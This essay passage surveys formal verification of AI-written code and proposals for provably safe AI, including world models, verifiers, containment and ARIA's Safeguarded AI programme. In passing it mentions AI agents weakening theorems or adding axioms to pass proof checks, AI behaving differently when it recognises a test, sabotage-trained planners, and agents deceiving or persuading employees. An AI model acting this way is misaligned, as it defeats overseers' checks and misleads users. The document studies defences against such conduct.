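One source of such correlation is that a model can copy a mistake from code it has been shown. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving three models 903 faulty C programs written by people, each with a correct description of the problem, and asking for specifications that the verifier Frama-C could check. They did not tell the models that the programs were faulty. A specification faithful to the description should make verification fail.

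Across 2,709 attempts, about a quarter of the specifications were valid and faithful. Frama-C accepted the faulty program in 185 cases. The researchers classified 74 of these specifications as too weak to exclude the bug and 111 as following the faulty code. In most of the remaining attempts, the specification was invalid, failed for the wrong reason or was too hard to classify.

These counts are approximate, because the researchers classified specifications automatically and agreement with human judgement was only moderate. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Because people wrote the faulty programs, the experiment does not measure how often a model repeats its own misreading.

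Specifications that copy the code are also easier to prove. One task asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and grows by adding all neighbouring cells. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. A model that saw only the code used the same formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the description as well, the model defined the number of cells step by step:

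c(1) = 1, c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

Proving that this agrees with the formula requires induction, and Frama-C's automatic provers could not find the proof. But this specification could expose a wrong formula, which the copied one could not do because it uses the same formula as the code. For correct programs, 22.7% of the specifications written from code alone passed verification, compared with 18.5% when the model was also given the description. A developer who keeps whichever specification is easiest to prove may therefore end up with specifications that copy the code.

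Some specification errors are easier to notice because they make the specification impossible to satisfy. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives a generated specification for finding the first longest string in a list. The specification mistakenly requires every occurrence of the result to come no later than any longest string. For the list "a", "a", the second occurrence comes after the first, so no answer satisfies the specification and every proof attempt fails.

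### Rules for accepting a proof

An AI agent that can edit a whole proof file may weaken the theorem, leave a gap in the proof or add a convenient axiom. EasyProver's rules prevent all three. The agent can change only what follows the theorem's statement. A separate program then decides whether to accept the proof, regardless of what the agent reports. It compiles the finished file with a protected copy of Lean, checks that the file contains no `sorry`, and compares its axioms with an approved list. The axiom check would also have exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

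Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses does not include assumptions stated in the theorem itself. For example, a theorem of the form "if the program is correct, then the program is correct" needs no special axioms, but it does not show that the program is correct. Someone still has to read the theorem statement, even if it was fixed in advance, because it may have been too weak from the start.

Rechecking a proof with a second, independently written kernel can catch a bug in the first, but not a wrong specification. EasyProver's final check reruns Lean without a second kernel. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues consider kernel bugs rare and see specifications that don't capture what was intended as the more serious weakness.

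Developers also need a rule for projects with incomplete proofs. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified Lean projects, counts a project as solved only if the agent has proved every specification. Easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and the code may violate a specification that remains unproved.

### Does a separate specification author help?

Ganguly and colleagues have one agent write each specification and another try to prove or refute it, so the prover can't choose an easier statement. But the first agent sees the program, so it may still copy the program's mistakes into the specification.

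Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification prevents copying but makes verification harder. In Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs, only 9.3% of specifications passed when the model saw the description and the function's signature but not its code. One reason is that these specifications include loop invariants, which depend on how the code works.

A sensible compromise would be to write the precondition and postcondition from the description, then keep them unchanged while another agent adds the invariants. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, but used the same model for both stages and did not keep the first stage's result unchanged. Dividing the work into stages did little by itself, raising the number of faithful specifications for the faulty programs from 676 to 680. Adding repeated revision, with feedback from the verifier and a model acting as judge,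 raised it to 799 (29.5%). Neither study tested whether two different models make independent mistakes.

### BRIDGE's cross-checks

*BRIDGE* (George, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) has a model write code, a specification, theorem statements and proofs, and checks them against each other. For example, a specification should accept a correct program and reject plausible wrong ones.

With the best prompting method, the specifications rejected 61 of 69 wrong programs but accepted the correct program in only 7 of 178 tasks. A specification that rejected every program would also reject all the wrong ones, so the 61 rejections mean little unless the specifications also accept correct programs.

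The proofs had the opposite weakness. In the most successful setting, models completed proofs for 34 of the 178 tasks, but only 4 of the theorem statements passed a strict check for substantial content, so at least 30 of the proofs were of statements that failed it.

One example calculates the fewest key presses needed to type a word whose letters are all different, when eight keys can each hold several letters. For each letter i, counting from 0, the program adds i/8 + 1, rounded down. For ten letters, the first eight need one press each and the other two need two, making 12. The specification repeats this sum and doesn't mention keys or require the total to be the smallest possible. If the program had mistakenly divided by 9, a specification copied from it would contain the same mistake.

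Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best current ones, so the success rates are probably out of date. But better models will not change what the comparison can detect. If every artifact is based on the same misreading, the comparison will find no inconsistency, and only an outside check, such as a test written by the user, can expose the mistake.

### What review caught in a quantum protocol

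Quantum key distribution protocols let two people create a shared secret key by measuring quantum particles and exchanging public messages. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean*, Ben-Shahar, Morag and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a machine-checked security proof for one such protocol. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

An earlier version written by AI calculated the key from Alice's and Bob's secret strings combined. Neither of them had both strings, so nobody could have carried out the protocol. Lean accepted this because a mathematical function can take both strings as input. A person reviewing the definitions noticed the mistake.

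The researchers then designed a small language for protocols. Each step can use only one person's private data and earlier public announcements. If Alice needs something from Bob, he has to announce it, and the attacker then knows it too. Lean now rejects any protocol that breaks this rule, so reviewers no longer have to look for that mistake in every protocol. They still have to check that the language's definitions are right.

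Their definition of security needed similar care. It compares the real protocol with an ideal one that replaces the final keys with a fresh random string:

½ ‖real − ideal‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures how well anyone could distinguish the two. If the protocol always stops without producing a key, there is no key to replace, so the two are identical and the useless protocol counts as perfectly secure. The researchers therefore also proved an upper limit on how often the protocol stops without producing a key when nobody interferes and the noise affects each particle independently.

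Human review works best when the trusted part is much shorter than AlphaProof Code's 26,000 lines. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures what people want, but not about what it literally requires.

### Attempts on ordinary software

Metz reports in the New York Times that start-ups including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use Lean to verify the world's software. He notes that software is messier than mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries.

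Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver on new AI-written code. An agent wrote Rust solutions to 2,356 programming exercises. Of these solutions, 2,045 passed their tests, could be translated into Lean, and gave the same outputs in both languages. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs (52.7%).

The rate was 84.1% for statements about special cases, such as an empty list, but only 31.0% for explicit contracts. It was 66.7% for easy exercises and 37.6% for hard ones. Many of these proofs have to establish that the answer is right and also that no addition overflows and no loop reads outside an array. The unresolved statements may be false or just hard to prove. Each proof covers a single statement, so the results do not mean that half the programs were fully verified.

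The test also excluded much of what ordinary software contains: programs that keep data between calls, hash tables, functions that capture surrounding variables, and unrestricted sharing of memory. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models had trouble writing specifications for programs that manage memory by hand. Most of the specifications they wrote either did not compile or gave the verifier too little information, for example about how a function changes memory.

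AI agents do not reliably complete even small, self-contained tasks. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 tasks that used Lean, Dafny or a format for logical proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 on average.

Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks for coding agents to require proofs as well as tests. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 random tests, since (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 Verina problems and then try to prove each program right or wrong:

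| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 |
| Failed a test | 10 |
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 29 |
| Passed the tests but proved wrong | 0 |
| Passed the tests, with no proof either way | 113 |

The researchers concede that most of the 113 unsettled programs are probably correct. The result measures how often the model could prove its code correct, not how often the code was wrong. EasyProver has since settled all 189 of Verina's proof tasks, so the gap between writing correct code and proving it correct has narrowed for small functions.

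To test the idea on real software, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six known bugs in Python projects, selected from about twenty attempts. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library whose tests had missed it. The code was meant to list the rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place, but it compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given the list 1, 0, it therefore accepted 1, 0, even though neither element had moved.

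The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original at every position. The faulty code violates it and the corrected code satisfies it, but code that accepted no rearrangements would also satisfy it. The researchers knew what each bug was before writing its specification, so the six cases do not show that such specifications would find unknown bugs. Programs that span many files, repeatedly change data or do several things at once remain an open problem.

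OSS-Verify largely avoids the question of intent, because almost every user wants a library not to crash.

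## Can formal proofs guarantee what an AI system will do?

Besides software that doesn't crash, people who worry about advanced AI want assurance that an AI won't help someone make a weapon, disable a power station or deceive its users, and some researchers hope to prove such things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot provide this assurance, because testers miss failures and an AI might behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

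Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose an AI plans the overnight charging of electric cars in one district. The local transformer can supply 2,000 kW, each charging car draws 7 kW, and the homes' other demand is at most 900 kW according to the world model. The specification is that total demand never exceeds 2,000 kW. A plan that charges at most 150 cars at once needs up to 150 · 7 + 900 = 1,950 kW, so the verifier approves it. A plan with 160 cars could reach 2,020 kW, so the verifier rejects it. The verifier doesn't examine how the AI chose the plan, so the planner can be a neural network that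 nobody understands, or even one trained to sabotage the grid.

This is the same argument as for the lift:

behaviours(plan in the real district) ⊆ behaviours(plan in the world model) ⊆ safe

The verifier proves only the second inclusion. If a cold night raises the homes' demand to 1,000 kW, the approved plan can overload the transformer even though its proof is valid. The chargers also have to carry out the approved plan. In addition, this specification would accept a plan that charged no cars. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready, much as Simplex does for a learned controller.

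### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
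| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can report after a limited time how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it provides a true upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a small kernel can check the proof.

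One system can combine a precise model of a car's sensors with a cruder model of other road users. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. If the world model is a simulator that nobody understands, even a flawless proof shows only that the AI is safe in that simulator.

### Weights, outputs and containment

"Provably safe AI" can refer to a proof about a neural network, about its output, or about the software that confines it. Researchers have made much more progress on some of these than on others.

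A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, points out that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers is irrelevant to the actual network. In common 32-bit arithmetic, for example, rounding makes (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equal 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1.

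Proofs about neural networks have succeeded only in narrow cases, such as showing that tiny changes to one image don't alter the network's answer, or certifying learned controllers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes another approach, in which a program analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that this algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted algorithm, so its guarantee applies only when people run that code instead of the network.

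Code that an AI writes is much easier to verify, as SafeJIT shows. Plans can also be easier to verify if a good world model exists, as in the charging example. But much of what a chatbot produces is advice and conversation, for which nobody has a formal specification. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace general-purpose AI, because explicit programs won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also notes that a simple loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them.

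The software that confines an AI is ordinary software, so existing verification methods apply to it. seL4 can keep programs apart, and Cedar's verified model denies every request that a rule forbids. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

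Containment limits what an AI can reach, but not what it does with the access it has. For example, a proof can guarantee that software lets an AI agent send email only to addresses within its company. The agent could still give an employee false information or persuade them to forward a confidential file.

### "It can't do what's provably impossible"

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) went further than the later proposal by calling proof the only path to guaranteed control of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The paper's reason was that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

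In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code. Powerful chips would run nothing else. Deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would likewise act only after checking a proof of safety, and the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build in such checks. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier goals, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

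The quoted sentence is true, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A proof shows that something is impossible in a model of the system, and attacks such as Rowhammer and Spectre exploit places where the real system differs from the model. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than people at finding such differences. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the hardware verified as well, which would remove many of these vulnerabilities. But as Fetzer argued about computers in general, some assumption about the physical device always remains.

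Tegmark and Omohundro do not establish that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They give good reasons to think that other methods provide no guarantee, but this doesn't show that proof will provide one for AGI. In a paper with Dalrymple and others, they present their approach as one part of a portfolio and accept that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees.

### Can anyone model people, biology and harm?

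The most detailed criticism comes from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He starts with the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to check its Mars landing software, but the verification did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

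Dickson concludes that no engineered system has a strong guarantee about its physical behaviour. The proofs about cars and robots are a partial exception because they cover motion, but only while the motion fits the model.

His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA only if the result is provably harmless. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation followed one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain.

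One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A specification could require the machine to refuse any order that shares 50 consecutive letters with a listed genome, and proving that its software does this needs no model of the body. But the rule would miss unknown pathogens and variants that encode the same proteins with different letters. Dickson's objection does apply to another of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, which asks for proof that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a bound. That proof would require knowing what the sequence would do.

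A second reply is to use a conservative model, which allows for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in every case. For example, the charging plan's model assumes only a limit on the homes' total demand, so it doesn't need to predict when anyone boils a kettle. The braking proof similarly assumes only a limit on pedestrians' speed.

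This is harder for a chatbot. Dickson points out that its makers can't know who will read a reply or where they will post it, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone removes its context. If the model of readers allows any reaction, every reply could lead to harm and the verifier would approve none. For the verifier to approve some replies, the model has to exclude some reactions, which requires evidence about how people behave.

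A guarantee can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which an AI acts for n steps and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the AI is safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps if people use the pause to correct the model. If they change nothing, ten periods of 100 steps have the same 37% bound as one period of 1,000. The proof can't supply ε, which has to come from observation. Engineers have years of measurements for transformers, but nobody has comparable data on how a society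 will respond to a new kind of AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions. But this doesn't show that a world model good enough for a safety proof is possible. A plan can succeed if the AI predicts the few events the plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant outcome. The AI's predictions might also be in a form that people can't audit.

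Their stronger, more general reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Both points are reasonable, because writing down the assumptions is useful but doesn't make them true.

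An older objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Gaps in biology are therefore a more serious problem for AI safety than future changes in physics.

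Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition that settles disputed cases. Limiting the rule to advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm can fail when an AI optimises for it. For example, if the specification measured harm by complaints, a chatbot could satisfy it by giving dangerous advice pleasantly enough to avoid complaints.

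In 2024, Dickson expected that AI would not help much with these problems until it was superintelligent, if ever. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, and proofs have since become much easier to produce. But the large proofs of 2026 are about software, so they are not evidence of similar progress in modelling bodies or societies.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies and countries could check each other's proofs with little need for trust, much as countries check compliance with nuclear treaties. Dickson replies that checking a proof doesn't show whether a particular machine matches it. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can check the proof but can't see whether the server runs the system it describes. Even a machine on the user's own desk could have a hidden defect or a backdoor. He expects guarantees about physical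 machines to require continuous physical inspection.

One proposed remedy is hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. Such a device could use its key to sign a statement of which program it is running, and after tampering it could no longer produce a valid signature. Users would still have to trust that the manufacturer built the device as designed and that the device detects every kind of tampering. Ammann treats the problem as open. She writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about "the system in question, and not some other system".

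### What has ARIA's programme demonstrated?

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Ammann now directs it. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

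In 2025, nine teams began work on applications. One is studying how AI could coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The method uses many learning programs, each controlling some of the devices. The industry had not adopted it because it lacked safety guarantees.

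ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the needed abilities. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though the existing projects continue. One reason, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that the programme had wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

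The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-assisted verification and on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents it as an open question whether such methods can secure critical industrial software at a useful scale and speed.

So far, the programme has produced more groundwork than demonstrations. The physical application ARIA highlights is in pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. ARIA's page does not describe any AI system that already operates under a world model, specification and verifier together.

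Tegmark's recent work has also moved towards conventional software. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes his foundation's part in Signal Shot, the project to verify Signal's Rust code. People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and the project's tools list every unproved assumption.

The evidence therefore supports using proofs to secure the software around an AI and to check outputs in domains that people can model well, such as power limits, but not to guarantee that a general-purpose AI will never cause harm. Dalrymple himself no longer expects the science to make advanced AI reliable in time. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the Guardian that the next best option is to control and mitigate the downsides.
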